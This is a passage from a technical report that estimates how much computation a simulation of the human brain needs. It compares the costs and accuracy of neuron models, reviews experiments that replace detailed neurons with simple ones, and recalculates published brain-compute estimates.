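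Teeter and colleagues fitted their models to some of these recordings and tested them on others. They calculated the share of the variation in spike times that a model explained, in 10 ms windows, and divided it by the share that the neuron's other responses to the same input explained. A score of 100% means that the model predicts a response as well as the neuron's other responses do.

They began with the plain LIF model and added mechanisms to it, keeping the equations linear between spikes. The table gives median scores and the number of operations per step, counted by Izhikevich's rules and excluding synaptic input.

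| Model | Excitatory cells | Inhibitory cells | All cells | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIF | 68% | 75% | 70% | 5 |
| Threshold rises after each spike, reset fitted to the cell | 65% | 74% | 68% | 7 |
| Two slow currents follow each spike | 68% | 81% | 72% | 9 |
| Changing threshold and slow currents | 72% | 83% | 76% | 11 |
| The same, with a threshold that also follows the voltage | 75% | 84% | 78% | 15 |

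The plain LIF model, which Izhikevich called one of the worst to use, reaches 70% of the ceiling. Adding ten operations raises this by about seven percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the choice of cells, because the models with a changing threshold needed extra recordings that existed for only about 254 neurons. The plain model's main weakness is that it cannot adapt, so if it fires at the right rate for a weak current, it fires at the wrong rate for a strong one.

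In the second row, the rising threshold and fitted reset tracked the voltage between spikes better than the plain model did, but predicted the spikes worse. An estimator who cares about what a neuron sends to other neurons should therefore put little weight on how well a model traces the voltage, including the voltage scores in the section on time steps.

The results Carlsmith collected fall in the same range. In a 2012 review by Naud and Gerstner, adaptive integrate-and-fire models and a close relative predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, and 60 to 100% of those of fast-spiking inhibitory cells. One of the highest figures in his list comes from Brette and Gerstner in 2005, whose adaptive model placed 96% of spikes within 2 ms. But they were predicting the spikes of a detailed simulated neuron, which is easier than predicting those of a living cell because a simulation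 contains only the mechanisms its designers included.

More detail has not improved results much on this kind of test. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* describes detailed models of Allen Institute cells, tested on the same kind of noise. The models that fitted their training data best tended to predict the new spikes best, but some with a good fit predicted badly and some with a poor fit predicted well. In *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018) report that versions with active channels in the dendrites did not predict the cell body's spikes much better than versions with active channels only at the cell body.

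Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models at the University of Waterloo, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* that simple models seem to have beaten complex ones in contests to predict spikes because they have fewer parameters and so overfit less. A complex model can therefore lose such a contest even if its equations describe the neuron more accurately.

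### What a current into the cell body cannot test

In all of these recordings, the experimenter injects current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. A high score therefore shows that a simple model can convert current at the cell body into spikes, which few people in this debate doubt. It does not show how much arithmetic is needed to compute that current from synaptic input.

De Schutter told Carlsmith that there is no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a specified pattern of synaptic input across space and time. Experimenters can activate single synapses in sequence in a slice of tissue, but they cannot impose arbitrary patterns. This matters because some dendritic effects appear only when inputs arrive close together on the same branch. Slices also lack almost all of the background input that cells receive in a living brain.

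The retina partly avoids this problem, because experimenters can stimulate it with light, its natural input, and record the spikes that leave it. In a 2016 talk that Carlsmith lists, Markus Meister reported that the output of a simple filter followed by one non-linear step had an 80% correlation with a retinal cell's response to a naturalistic film. The cell's repeated responses had a correlation of about 85 to 90% with each other. The recorded responses already include any effect of the dendrites. However, some of the best-known dendritic effects, such as those in the apical dendrites of pyramidal cells, do not occur in the retina.

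It is also unclear how high a score has to be. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain relies on the timing of individual spikes or only on firing rates, and Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts. When Izhikevich and Edelman changed one spike among millions in a large simulation, the network's entire firing pattern was different within half a second. Real brains cope with noise that constantly shifts spikes, so they probably don't depend on the exact timing of each one. If a model misses a quarter of the explainable variation, the missing part may or may not be important. Stephen Baccus illustrated to Carlsmith how it could be important with the example of a model that misses a tiger in the bushes, since a correlation score doesn't take into account what a signal means.

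### Replacing the neurons in a network

If dendrites and channels matter to a circuit, taking them out should change what the circuit does. Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016), in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, tested this on the Blue Brain Project's simulation of a piece of cortex with 31,346 detailed neurons. They simplified the neurons in two stages to see which one changed the circuit's behavior.

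First they moved every synapse to the cell body. A signal from far out on a dendrite arrives late and weak, so they passed each synapse's current through a simple filter that delays and shrinks it. For a layer 5 pyramidal cell, the delay reached 35 ms and the shrinkage exceeded 90%. Without the filters, excitatory cells reproduced fewer than half of their original spikes on average, because inhibition that had acted on distant branches now hit the cell body at full strength. With the filters, the network switched from irregular firing to slow oscillations in almost the same way as before.

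Then they replaced each cell with an integrate-and-fire model that had extra currents and a changing threshold. The fit failed for 6,412 cells, a fifth of the total, so for these they used a model from another cell of the same class. The simplified network had about the same baseline activity as the original and fell into the same oscillations. But its responses to a burst of input from the thalamus were 25% weaker and spread less far. The correlation between neighbouring groups of cells faded over 176 µm instead of 284 µm. When they lowered the steady background drive from 100% to 93% of the level that makes a cell fire, the simplified network stayed more active than the original.

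Rössert and colleagues had fitted the neurons around one level of activity, the operating point, and the match was good there and worse elsewhere. They attributed much of the remaining difference to the simple network being slightly further from the threshold at which it begins to oscillate. Moving it closer restored much of the missing correlation, so the difference looks like a calibration error rather than a limitation of the simple neurons.

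The neurons that passed this test were also more complex than the name "point neuron" suggests, because each synapse kept its own filter. In tests on 200 single cells, grouping the synapses into at most 36 kinds made the match only somewhat worse. At three operations per filter, 36 filters would still take 108 operations per step, compared with five for the LIF neuron itself.

Arkhipov and colleagues simplified more drastically. Their model of layer 4 of the mouse primary visual cortex has 45,000 neurons, with the central 10,000 modeled in detail. They replaced those 10,000 with plain LIF neurons, kept the wiring, and adjusted the synaptic strengths by the same procedure as before. In one version a spike changed the voltage instantly, and in the other its effect rose or faded over time.

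Simplifying the neurons preserved mean firing rates and the effect of wiring. With both detailed and simple neurons, cells responded selectively to the angle of an edge when excitatory cells that prefer similar edges had stronger connections with each other. The selectivity nearly vanished when the researchers assigned the connection strengths at random.

The LIF networks reproduced other features less well. Three quarters of their cells were silent without a visual stimulus, compared with half or fewer in the detailed network. A 20 Hz rhythm largely disappeared with instantaneous synapses and partly came back, at 10 to 20 Hz, when the synapses had a time course. The largest error was in how much the cortex amplifies its input. In living mice, the thalamus provides 36% of the excitation that a layer 4 cell receives, and the rest comes from within the cortex. The detailed model gave 41%, the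 LIF model with instantaneous synapses 53%, and the LIF model with the more realistic synapses 68%.

More realistic synapses improved the rhythm but made the amplification worse, which suggests that the adjustment of the synaptic strengths was partly to blame. Arkhipov and colleagues say a better fitting procedure might have closed the gap. Their detailed neurons had passive dendrites, with channels only at the cell body, so the swap could not show what a network loses without dendritic spikes. They expect point models to miss the effects of those spikes.

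In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute ran a larger experiment with better simple neurons. They built two versions of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons in the same positions and with the same connections. One had about 50,000 detailed neurons at its centre, and the other consisted entirely of generalized LIF neurons of the kind that Teeter and colleagues had fitted. According to *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, which describes the software behind both, the two versions had firing rates and preferences for direction of movement similar to those recorded in mice. Simulating one second of activity took slightly over an hour on 384 processor cores for the detailed version and about three minutes on one core for the simple version, so the detailed version used nearly 8,000 times as much processor time. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual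 cortex* uses a 51,978-neuron model derived from this work to carry out visual tasks.

### Simple neurons that do something

A network can match recordings without being useful, so the more direct test for an estimate of task performance is whether simple neurons can produce behaviour. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tried this for the fruit fly in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, using a wiring diagram that other researchers had traced from electron microscope images. Their model has 127,400 LIF neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each connection's strength is its number of synapses, and its sign depends on the sending cell's predicted neurotransmitter. They took the other properties from earlier studies and could adjust only the size of the voltage change that a single synapse causes.

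They then made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run, but in just one run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random.

For a broader test, they activated each of 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region in the model, and compared the results with live flies in which they had switched on the same cells with light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. It was therefore right about 101 types, or 95%. That figure slightly overstates how well the model did, because only 14 types had any effect, and always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time. Finding 10 of those 14 with one false alarm is still impressive for a model with a single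 adjustable number.

Fixing two of the model's failures would not require a detailed model of the spike. One cell type, Phantom, drives feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. In the model no neuron fires without input, so inhibiting a silent cell does nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to work by releasing neuropeptides, slow chemical messengers that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so their test concerns which cells drive which others.

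Modellers of the roundworm *C. elegans* lack measurements of its cells and synapses, and without them more detailed neuron models do not help much. Simulating all 302 of its neurons at 8 million operations per millisecond each, the figure for a detailed layer 5 cell, would take about 2.4e12 FLOP/s, a few percent of what one V100 graphics chip can do. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. A newer simulation connects the nervous system to a body in a simulated environment, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that it covers only 136 of the 302 neurons.

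Spaun, Eliasmith's best-known model, performs tasks closer to human ones. It has 2.5 million LIF neurons and about 8 billion connections. It receives images of digits through a simulated eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Without modification, the same network recognises handwritten digits, recalls lists, counts, plays a gambling game and completes patterns like those in intelligence tests. Its recall errors depend on a digit's position in the list much as human errors do.

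Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, objected that Spaun was "not a brain model" because its neurons were so simple. Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) replied with *BioSpaun*, in which they replaced the LIF neurons in one of Spaun's visual areas with neurons of 20 compartments and nine types of ion channel. Digit recognition accuracy stayed at 94%. They made the same change in a frontal area that tracks the current task, again with no visible effect on performance.

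BioSpaun shows that this design works with either kind of neuron, but that isn't evidence that the brain doesn't use the extra detail. The method behind Spaun starts from a function that the modeller wants and calculates connection strengths that produce it from whatever neurons are available. *Constructing functional models from biophysically-detailed neurons* (Duggins and Eliasmith, 2022) extended that method and trained networks that could multiply, oscillate and hold a value in memory with each of four neuron models: LIF, Izhikevich, a four-variable point model and a four-compartment pyramidal cell. A brain that evolved with dendrites may still use them in ways that nobody has thought to build into a model.

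According to the Open Philanthropy notes, Eliasmith's models of attention need more neurons than seems realistic, and the number would drop sharply if the dendrites had certain non-linear responses. So simple neurons can still perform the same function, but more of them are needed. An estimate that multiplies 86 billion by the compute needed to simulate one LIF neuron does not account for these extra neurons.

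### Where the experts disagree

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks integrate-and-fire neurons "or something like them" are enough. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, he compares the problem to copying a car. The copy needs an engine and wheels, but the thread count on the bolts matters only to someone repairing that particular car. He believes discrete spikes at particular times are important, but the details of how a cell generates them are not. He spent much of his doctorate on the idea that dendrites are what separate real brains from artificial networks, but came to think that a handful of artificial neurons could replace each real one.

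Artificial neural networks partly support Eliasmith's case for simple neuron models. Their units add up inputs and apply a simple function, which designers can swap for another with little effect. These networks have learned very complex tasks, and no network of more biologically realistic units can match their record. Eliasmith also points to his own models, which reproduce behaviour and physiological data without complicated neurons. He thinks this would be much less likely if the brain did those tasks through mechanisms that his models omit.

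Another argument for simplicity is that little information passes through a neuron. Carlsmith's rough calculation is that a cell receives perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second, and some experts take such limits as a sign that the processing between input and output is simple. Christiano pointed out that a small input can still require a large computation. Factoring is an example, though presumably not one that neurons perform. The number RSA-240 is only about 800 bits long, but finding its prime factors took about 900 years of processor-core time.

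Izhikevich-type models reproduce behaviours that a plain LIF neuron cannot. Carlsmith finds it plausible that two of these, slowing down under steady input and delaying a spike according to the strength of the input, matter for performing tasks. Zador says that a model of the brain needs some mechanisms that outlast a single spike, and he lists slow variables in the spike generator among the candidates, though he would bet on changes in the synapses. Slow currents and a moving threshold improved the fits by Teeter and colleagues and take few operations, so including them adds little to a compute estimate.

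Researchers who think that dendrites or channels matter want evidence that models can leave them out. De Schutter told Carlsmith that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and persist as "the way we do things". He thinks that evolution works by adding complexity, for good reasons, and that researchers should study the mechanisms in full before deciding what to leave out. Druckmann stresses that some dendritic effects occur only when inputs are clustered, so ordinary tests would miss them. In recordings from living rats, Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic spikes probably have some function.

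Adam Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he says that point neurons are probably not enough to explain how the brain learns, because dendrites may carry the error signals that guide changes in synapses, but he doesn't expect this to need much computation. His favourite example is a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce its rhythms well, and very different combinations of channels and synapses produce the same rhythm. He suspects that much of the molecular machinery keeps the circuit reliable and adds little to what it computes. Eve Marder, who has studied this circuit for much of her career, told Carlsmith that the machinery also allows smooth changes from one rhythm to another, which most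 models fail to capture.

Detailed models have problems of their own. In *Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?*, Almog and Korngreen (2016) gave three published models of layer 5 pyramidal cells three simple computational challenges. They concluded that current models of this type are ad hoc and work poorly outside the problems they were designed for. This weakens the arguments on both sides, because a simple model that matches a detailed one may be reproducing its mistakes, and a surrogate network may use operations to reproduce features that no real cell has. Druckmann also doubts that the usual multicompartment models capture everything a neuron does.

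The successes of simple models may also be a biased sample. Larson warned Carlsmith that researchers publish the cases in which a simple model works, and that little can be learned from these about the cases in which none has worked yet. Marblestone replies that scientists have succeeded where they have experimental access. They understand the retina, the spinal cord and a few other circuits near the senses and muscles because they can control the inputs and measure the outputs, and he sees no sign that they tried everywhere and failed wherever neurons were complicated. His explanation is reasonable for the cortex, where nobody knows the inputs well enough for a fair attempt, but it is not evidence that simple models would work there.

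None of the experts claims to have proof. Zador says that his views rest mainly on gut feeling and scientific taste, and that a researcher's background shapes opinions throughout the field. Several people Carlsmith interviewed expect a model simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley to be enough, but he cautions that the way he found them probably favoured low estimates. Shiu and Arkhipov, who led the fly and mouse models, both co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which treats the necessary level of detail as an open question.

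### What each test lets an estimator assume

The recordings with injected current support using a neuron model of about 15 operations per step to turn current into spikes. Adding decaying excitatory and inhibitory inputs brings this to about 20. The scores allow errors of several milliseconds, so a step of 1 ms is probably short enough. A step of 0.1 ms would raise the total from about 20 to about 200 operations per millisecond. The recordings don't justify leaving dendrites out of the count, so an estimator has to choose a number of operations for them on other grounds. For example, allowing 11 operations for each of 25 branches raises the total from 20 to about 300 per step.

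The swap experiments support using point neurons for a circuit in a steady state, if the synaptic currents have a realistic time course. The five-operation LIF neuron with instantaneous input reproduced the network's rhythm least accurately, so its cost is better treated as a lower bound than as a best guess. Rössert and colleagues' network drifted from the original as soon as the background drive changed, so one set of parameters may not work in every brain state. A program could switch between several sets, which would take more memory but hardly any extra arithmetic, though Rössert and colleagues did not try this.

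The fly model and Spaun show that LIF neurons are enough for certain behaviours when the wiring is right. They do not show that the brain would keep all its abilities if one LIF neuron replaced each real one. Spaun has about 0.003% as many neurons as a human brain. If Zador is right that a handful of simple units can replace a neuron, and a handful means five, the 20 operations become 100.

Someone who gives more weight to the doubts of De Schutter and Druckmann could use the compact surrogate for the layer 5 cell, which takes 7,000 operations per millisecond. No behavioural experiment so far has needed that much computation, but none has ruled out that the human cortex needs it. The millions of operations in a full multicompartment model are harder to justify for task performance, because other cells receive only the modelled cell's spikes.

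Emulation may also require modelling ion channels. Eliasmith and colleagues simulated tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, acting on BioSpaun's visual area. The model recognised digits almost as well as before with half of the channels blocked, but did no better than chance with 72% blocked. They could not have run this experiment on the original Spaun, because its LIF neurons have no sodium channels.

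## Scaling the cost per neuron to a whole brain

Getting from one neuron to a whole brain takes a single multiplication:

neuron term in FLOP/s = number of neurons × operations per simulated millisecond × 1,000

For the LIF model, 86 billion neurons × 5 FLOP per millisecond × 1,000 milliseconds per second gives 4.3e14 FLOP/s. The table repeats the calculation for the other models, using the per-millisecond counts from the earlier sections.

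| Model | Operations per ms | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIF, 1 ms steps | 5 | 5,000 | 4.3e14 |
| Izhikevich, 1 ms steps | 13 | 13,000 | 1.1e15 |
| Adaptive LIF with decaying inputs | 20 | 20,000 | 1.7e15 |
| The same with 25 dendritic branches | 300 | 300,000 | 2.6e16 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 0.1 ms steps | 1,200 | 1.2 million | 1.0e17 |
| Compact surrogate for the layer 5 cell | 7,000 | 7 million | 6.0e17 |
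| Multicompartment layer 5 cell | 3.2 to 8.1 million | 3.2 to 8.1 billion | 2.8e20 to 7.0e20 |
| Seven-layer surrogate for the same cell | 18 million | 18 billion | 1.5e21 |

The last three rows are calculated as if every neuron in the brain were a thick-tufted pyramidal cell, one of the largest types in the cortex, so they are too high even if this much detail matters. The models that Izhikevich placed between his own and Hodgkin-Huxley need intermediate amounts of compute, from 6e15 FLOP/s for FitzHugh-Nagumo to 5e16 FLOP/s for Morris-Lecar.

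All the figures in the table are for a program that updates every neuron at every time step. If the program updated a neuron only when a spike reached it, the total would no longer depend on the time step, and the neuron term would rise with the firing rate. The Hodgkin-Huxley model does not suit this scheme because its equations have no explicit solution that would let the program jump from one incoming spike to the next.

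*Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives the Hodgkin-Huxley model 1,200 FLOPs "at 1 ms resolution", but Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 already covers ten steps of 0.1 ms. A reader who takes it as the count for a single 1 ms step, and then shortens the step to 0.1 ms, will multiply by ten a second time and overestimate the whole-brain total tenfold.

It also converts the 1,200 to 1.2 million FLOP/s per compartment, which suggests that a cell with 200 compartments needs 2.4e8 FLOP/s. The bottom-up count for the layer 5 cell is 3.2e9 FLOP/s, about 13 times as much. That cell has far more channel types per compartment than the squid axon, and its simulation uses a time step of 0.025 ms.

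### Where the neuron term overtakes the synapse term

A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each active 0.1 to 1 times a second, receives 100 to 10,000 spikes a second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, the range Carlsmith uses, the synapse term is 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron. For 86 billion neurons, the total is 8.6e12 to 8.6e16 FLOP/s.

The two terms are equal when:

FLOPs per spike = 1,000 × operations per ms / spikes arriving per second

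The number of neurons cancels from both sides, so the crossover is the same for a mouse and a human if their neurons have the same number of synapses and the same firing rate. The table gives the amount of computation per spike at which the two terms are equal. If a spike takes less computation than this, the neuron term is larger.

| Model | 100 spikes arriving per second | 1,000 per second | 10,000 per second |
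|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Izhikevich | 130 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive LIF with decaying inputs | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 12,000 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Compact surrogate | 70,000 | 7,000 | 700 |

At 1 FLOP per incoming spike, the LIF model needs more computation than the synapses when the neuron receives fewer than 5,000 spikes a second. In the busiest case, 10,000 spikes a second, it needs half as much as the synapses. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs more than the synapses even at 100 FLOPs per spike, though only 1.2 times as much in the busiest case.

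That last margin depends on the firing rate. *Energetics of the brain and AI* assumes about 8,000 synapses per neuron and calculates that an average above 3.1 spikes per second would use more energy than the brain normally consumes. At that limit, each neuron would receive about 25,000 spikes per second. Processing them would take twice as many FLOPs as the Hodgkin-Huxley updates if each spike took 100 FLOPs, and five times as many as the LIF updates if each took 1 FLOP. Few people think the real average is near that limit.

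Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, derive the same comparison from the simulator's side. They write the work for one second of simulated time as:

(cost of one update × N / dt) + (cost of one spike delivery × F × N × p)

The computation spent on updating neurons is negligible only if F × p × dt, multiplied by the computation per spike delivery and divided by the computation per update, is much greater than 1. Here F is the firing rate, p the number of synapses per neuron and dt the time step. At 1 spike per second, with 10,000 synapses per neuron and a step of 0.1 ms, F × p × dt is 1, so each neuron receives one spike per update on average. An update takes more computation than a delivery, so the updates should dominate. With the operation counts used here, the updates at that step would take five times as much arithmetic as the deliveries for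 LIF neurons, and 120 times as much for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

### Both terms together

The combined totals below assume that each neuron receives 1,000 spikes a second, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Lennie's synapse count gives an average of about 3,900 synapses per neuron, so 1,000 arrivals a second correspond to a firing rate of about a quarter of a spike a second, slightly above his best estimate for the cortex.

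| Model | Total at 1 FLOP per spike | Neuron share | Total at 100 FLOPs per spike | Neuron share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 5.2e14 | 83% | 9.0e15 | 5% |
| Izhikevich | 1.2e15 | 93% | 9.7e15 | 12% |
| Adaptive LIF with decaying inputs | 1.8e15 | 95% | 1.0e16 | 17% |
| The same with 25 branches | 2.6e16 | over 99% | 3.4e16 | 75% |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.0e17 | over 99% | 1.1e17 | 92% |
| Compact surrogate | 6.0e17 | over 99% | 6.1e17 | 99% |
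| Multicompartment | 2.8e20 to 7.0e20 | over 99% | 2.8e20 to 7.0e20 | over 99% |

When synapses need little compute, the total is almost proportional to the compute the neuron model needs, and moving from LIF to Hodgkin-Huxley multiplies it by 200. At 100 FLOPs per spike, the same move multiplies the total by 12, and moving from LIF to Izhikevich changes it by only 8%. The Izhikevich total in the first case, 1.2e15 FLOP/s, is close to the 1e15 FLOP/s that *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still takes from Carlsmith.

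Some of the totals that use the high figure of 100 FLOPs per spike count the same work twice. Carlsmith chose this figure partly to cover an estimate by Sarpeshkar, who allows 40 FLOPs per spike for the synapse's gradual response over about 20 ms. The adaptive LIF model in the third row already computes this decay once per step for all its inputs together. Brette and colleagues show that this shortcut is exact for synapses whose conductances decay exponentially at the same rate. For such synapses, the low figure is the right one to combine with a neuron model that has decaying inputs.

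The shortcut fails for synapses whose response saturates, because each one needs its own record. Real synapses also release transmitter unreliably, and drawing a random number for each arrival would take more than 1 FLOP. Carlsmith guesses that this would add little, though De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complex ways.

Spikes also take time to travel, so a simulator has to store each one and retrieve it when it is due to arrive. Brette and colleagues estimate that this raises the cost of delivery by a small factor that does not depend on the time step. Most of that cost is memory traffic, which FLOP/s does not measure.

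### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes only one input from the first table. The two rows on synapses show the synapse term, and the other rows show the neuron term.

| Input | Change | FLOP/s | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 61 to 99 billion | 7.3e16 to 1.2e17 | 1.6 |
| Operations per exponential (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1 to 40 | 5.7e16 to 2.6e17 | 4.5 |
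| Model outside the cortex, with Hodgkin-Huxley inside it | LIF to Hodgkin-Huxley | 2.0e16 to 1.0e17 | 5 |
| Time step (LIF) | 1 to 0.1 ms | 4.3e14 to 4.3e15 | 10 |
| Time step (Izhikevich) | 1 to 0.1 ms | 1.1e15 to 1.2e16 | 11 |
| Time step (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 0.1 to 0.01 ms | 1.0e17 to 1.0e18 | 10 |
| FLOPs per arriving spike, at 1,000 arrivals per second | 1 to 100 | 8.6e13 to 8.6e15 | 100 |
| Spikes arriving per neuron per second, at 1 FLOP each | 100 to 10,000 | 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 | 100 |
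| Point model | LIF to Hodgkin-Huxley | 4.3e14 to 1.0e17 | 240 |
| Shape of the cell | Hodgkin-Huxley to multicompartment | 1.0e17 to between 2.8e20 and 7.0e20 | 2,700 to 6,800 |

The choice of neuron count changes the whole-brain estimate by less than a factor of two, even across Goriely's full range. It also changes the synapse term if the estimate multiplies the neuron count by synapses per neuron, but not if it starts from a total number of synapses in the brain.

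The number of operations assumed per exponential matters a little more. Raising it to 40, four times Izhikevich's figure, multiplies the Hodgkin-Huxley total by only 2.5. Reading the rates from tables instead lowers the total to about 4.3e16. Shortening the Hodgkin-Huxley step from 0.1 to 0.05 ms, which forward Euler seems to need, doubles the total.

The time step can change the estimate by much more than that. Carlsmith notes that some properties of integrate-and-fire networks come out right only with steps as short as 0.001 ms. At that step the LIF model takes 5,000 operations per millisecond, so a brain of LIF neurons would need 4.3e17 FLOP/s, four times as much as the Hodgkin-Huxley brain in the first table. But Eliasmith typically uses 1 ms steps in his task-performing models. For simple models meant to perform tasks, a step of 0.1 to 1 ms looks reasonable, which leaves a tenfold range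 in the compute required.

Changing one input at a time ignores how the time step depends on the model. With the time steps that kept every spike on time in the tests by Valadez-Godínez and colleagues, a whole brain of LIF neurons needs 4.3e15 FLOP/s and one of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons needs 2.1e17, so the factor of 240 between them falls to 48. An estimator who changes the model should therefore choose the time step again.

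The neuron model, the number of FLOPs per spike and the number of arriving spikes can each change their part of the estimate by a factor of a hundred or more. The last two hardly affect the total for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. At 1,000 arriving spikes a second, going from 1 FLOP per spike to 100 adds 8% to the Hodgkin-Huxley total but multiplies the LIF total by 17.

### Mixing models in one brain

Nothing requires the same model for every neuron. The cortex has about 16 billion of the 86 billion, and most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum, tiny neurons with only a handful of inputs each. A modeller might reasonably give the cortex Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and use LIF neurons everywhere else:

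16 billion × 1.2 million + 70 billion × 5,000 = 1.92e16 + 3.5e14, or about 2.0e16 FLOP/s

Simulating 70 billion neurons with the LIF model and the rest with Hodgkin-Huxley takes a fifth of the arithmetic needed to simulate every neuron with Hodgkin-Huxley. The LIF neurons make up four fifths of the brain's neurons but account for less than 2% of the arithmetic in the mixed simulation.

The estimate therefore depends on the number of cortical neurons, which is less certain than the number in the whole brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individual brains ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion. The lowest and highest averages give estimates of 1.3e16 and 2.6e16, which differ by a factor of two.

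A small group of neurons can account for much of the total computation if they need detailed models. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 240 times as much computation as an LIF neuron, so if all but one in 240 neurons can be modelled as LIF and the rest need Hodgkin-Huxley, those detailed neurons account for about half of the neuron term. The effect is far larger for multicompartment cells. If 1% of the brain's neurons needed the smaller version of the layer 5 model, they would take 2.8e18 FLOP/s, 27 times as much as modelling the entire brain with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

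Different mixtures of neuron models can give nearly the same total. Using compact surrogates for the cortex and LIF neurons elsewhere takes 1.1e17 FLOP/s, almost the same as using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons for the whole brain. A reader therefore can't tell from a total of 1e17 FLOP/s alone whether the estimate includes dendrites.

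## Which neuron model published brain estimates assume

Few published estimates of the brain's computing power specify the neuron model they assume, but readers can usually infer it from the factors multiplied. Multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate counts only arriving spikes and omits the neurons' own updates. Using the number of time steps per second instead of the firing rate also counts the steps in which no spike arrives. If an estimate has a separate neuron term, dividing it by the number of neurons and then by 1,000 gives the operations per neuron per millisecond. Readers can compare the result with 5 for the LIF model, 13 for the Izhikevich model, 1,200 for Hodgkin-Huxley and 3 to 8 million for the detailed layer 5 cell.

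### Estimates that count only synapses

The most common method counts one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse. Merkle, in *Brain limits*, treated these operations as analog additions. In 1989 he multiplied about 1e15 synapses by 10 spikes per second to get 1e16 operations per second. He also estimated about 2e15 from the energy a spike uses to travel a given distance and the number of synapses along the way.

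Carlsmith lists eight more estimates of this type, including those by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). The totals range from about 1e12 to 1e17. The estimates use different units (operations, calculations, bits or FLOPs), but most of the spread comes from the synapse counts and firing rates.

None of the four estimates in the table includes a term for neurons. The last two columns show the share of the total that neurons would make up if 1e11 of them were added to each estimate, first as LIF neurons with 1 ms steps (5e14 FLOP/s) and then as Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with 0.1 ms steps (1.2e17 FLOP/s).

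| Estimate | Synapses | Operations per second at each | Published total | Neuron share with LIF | Neuron share with Hodgkin-Huxley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 | 33% | 99% |
| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 | 1e16 | 5% | 92% |
| Kurzweil | 1e14 | 200 | 2e16 | 2% | 86% |
| Bostrom | 5e14 | 100, at 5 bits each | 1e17 | 0.5% | 55% |

Adding LIF neurons would hardly change Bostrom's total, but only because he assumed a firing rate of 100 spikes per second. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the range that Lennie's energy argument supports, Bostrom's synapses would receive 5e13 to 5e14 spikes per second. At one FLOP per spike, the LIF neurons would need one to ten times as much arithmetic as the synapses. Correcting the firing rate in an old estimate therefore also requires adding the missing neuron term.

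Dix, another author on the list, described the implied neuron in 2005 as one that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum is large enough. This is an LIF neuron without the leak, and the program updates it only when a spike arrives.

Robert Freitas published the lowest estimate, about 1e12 FLOP/s, in 1996. He started with 1e14 arriving spikes per second, counted each as one bit, and divided by the 64 bits in a supercomputer's standard number, which allows one FLOP for every 64 spikes. LIF updates for the 1e10 neurons he assumed would take 5e13 FLOP/s, fifty times his total.

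In 1958, John von Neumann assigned about 14 binary signals per second to each of 1e10 nerve cells, which gives roughly 1e11 bits per second. He did not count synapses separately.

### Kurzweil's allowance for dendrites

In 2005 Kurzweil published a much higher figure, 1e19 calculations per second, as an upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to capture someone's personality. He assumed 1e14 connections that could each transmit once every 5 ms, which gives about 1e16 synaptic events per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover non-linear interactions in the dendrites.

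This comes to 100,000 calculations per neuron per millisecond, about 80 times as many as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs and 14 times as many as the compact surrogate for the layer 5 cell needs. Most of that is due to the firing rate, because a connection that transmits every 5 ms needs a sending neuron that fires 200 times a second. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same allowance gives 1e16 to 1e17 calculations per second for the whole brain, or 100 to 1,000 per neuron per millisecond, which is no more than a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs.

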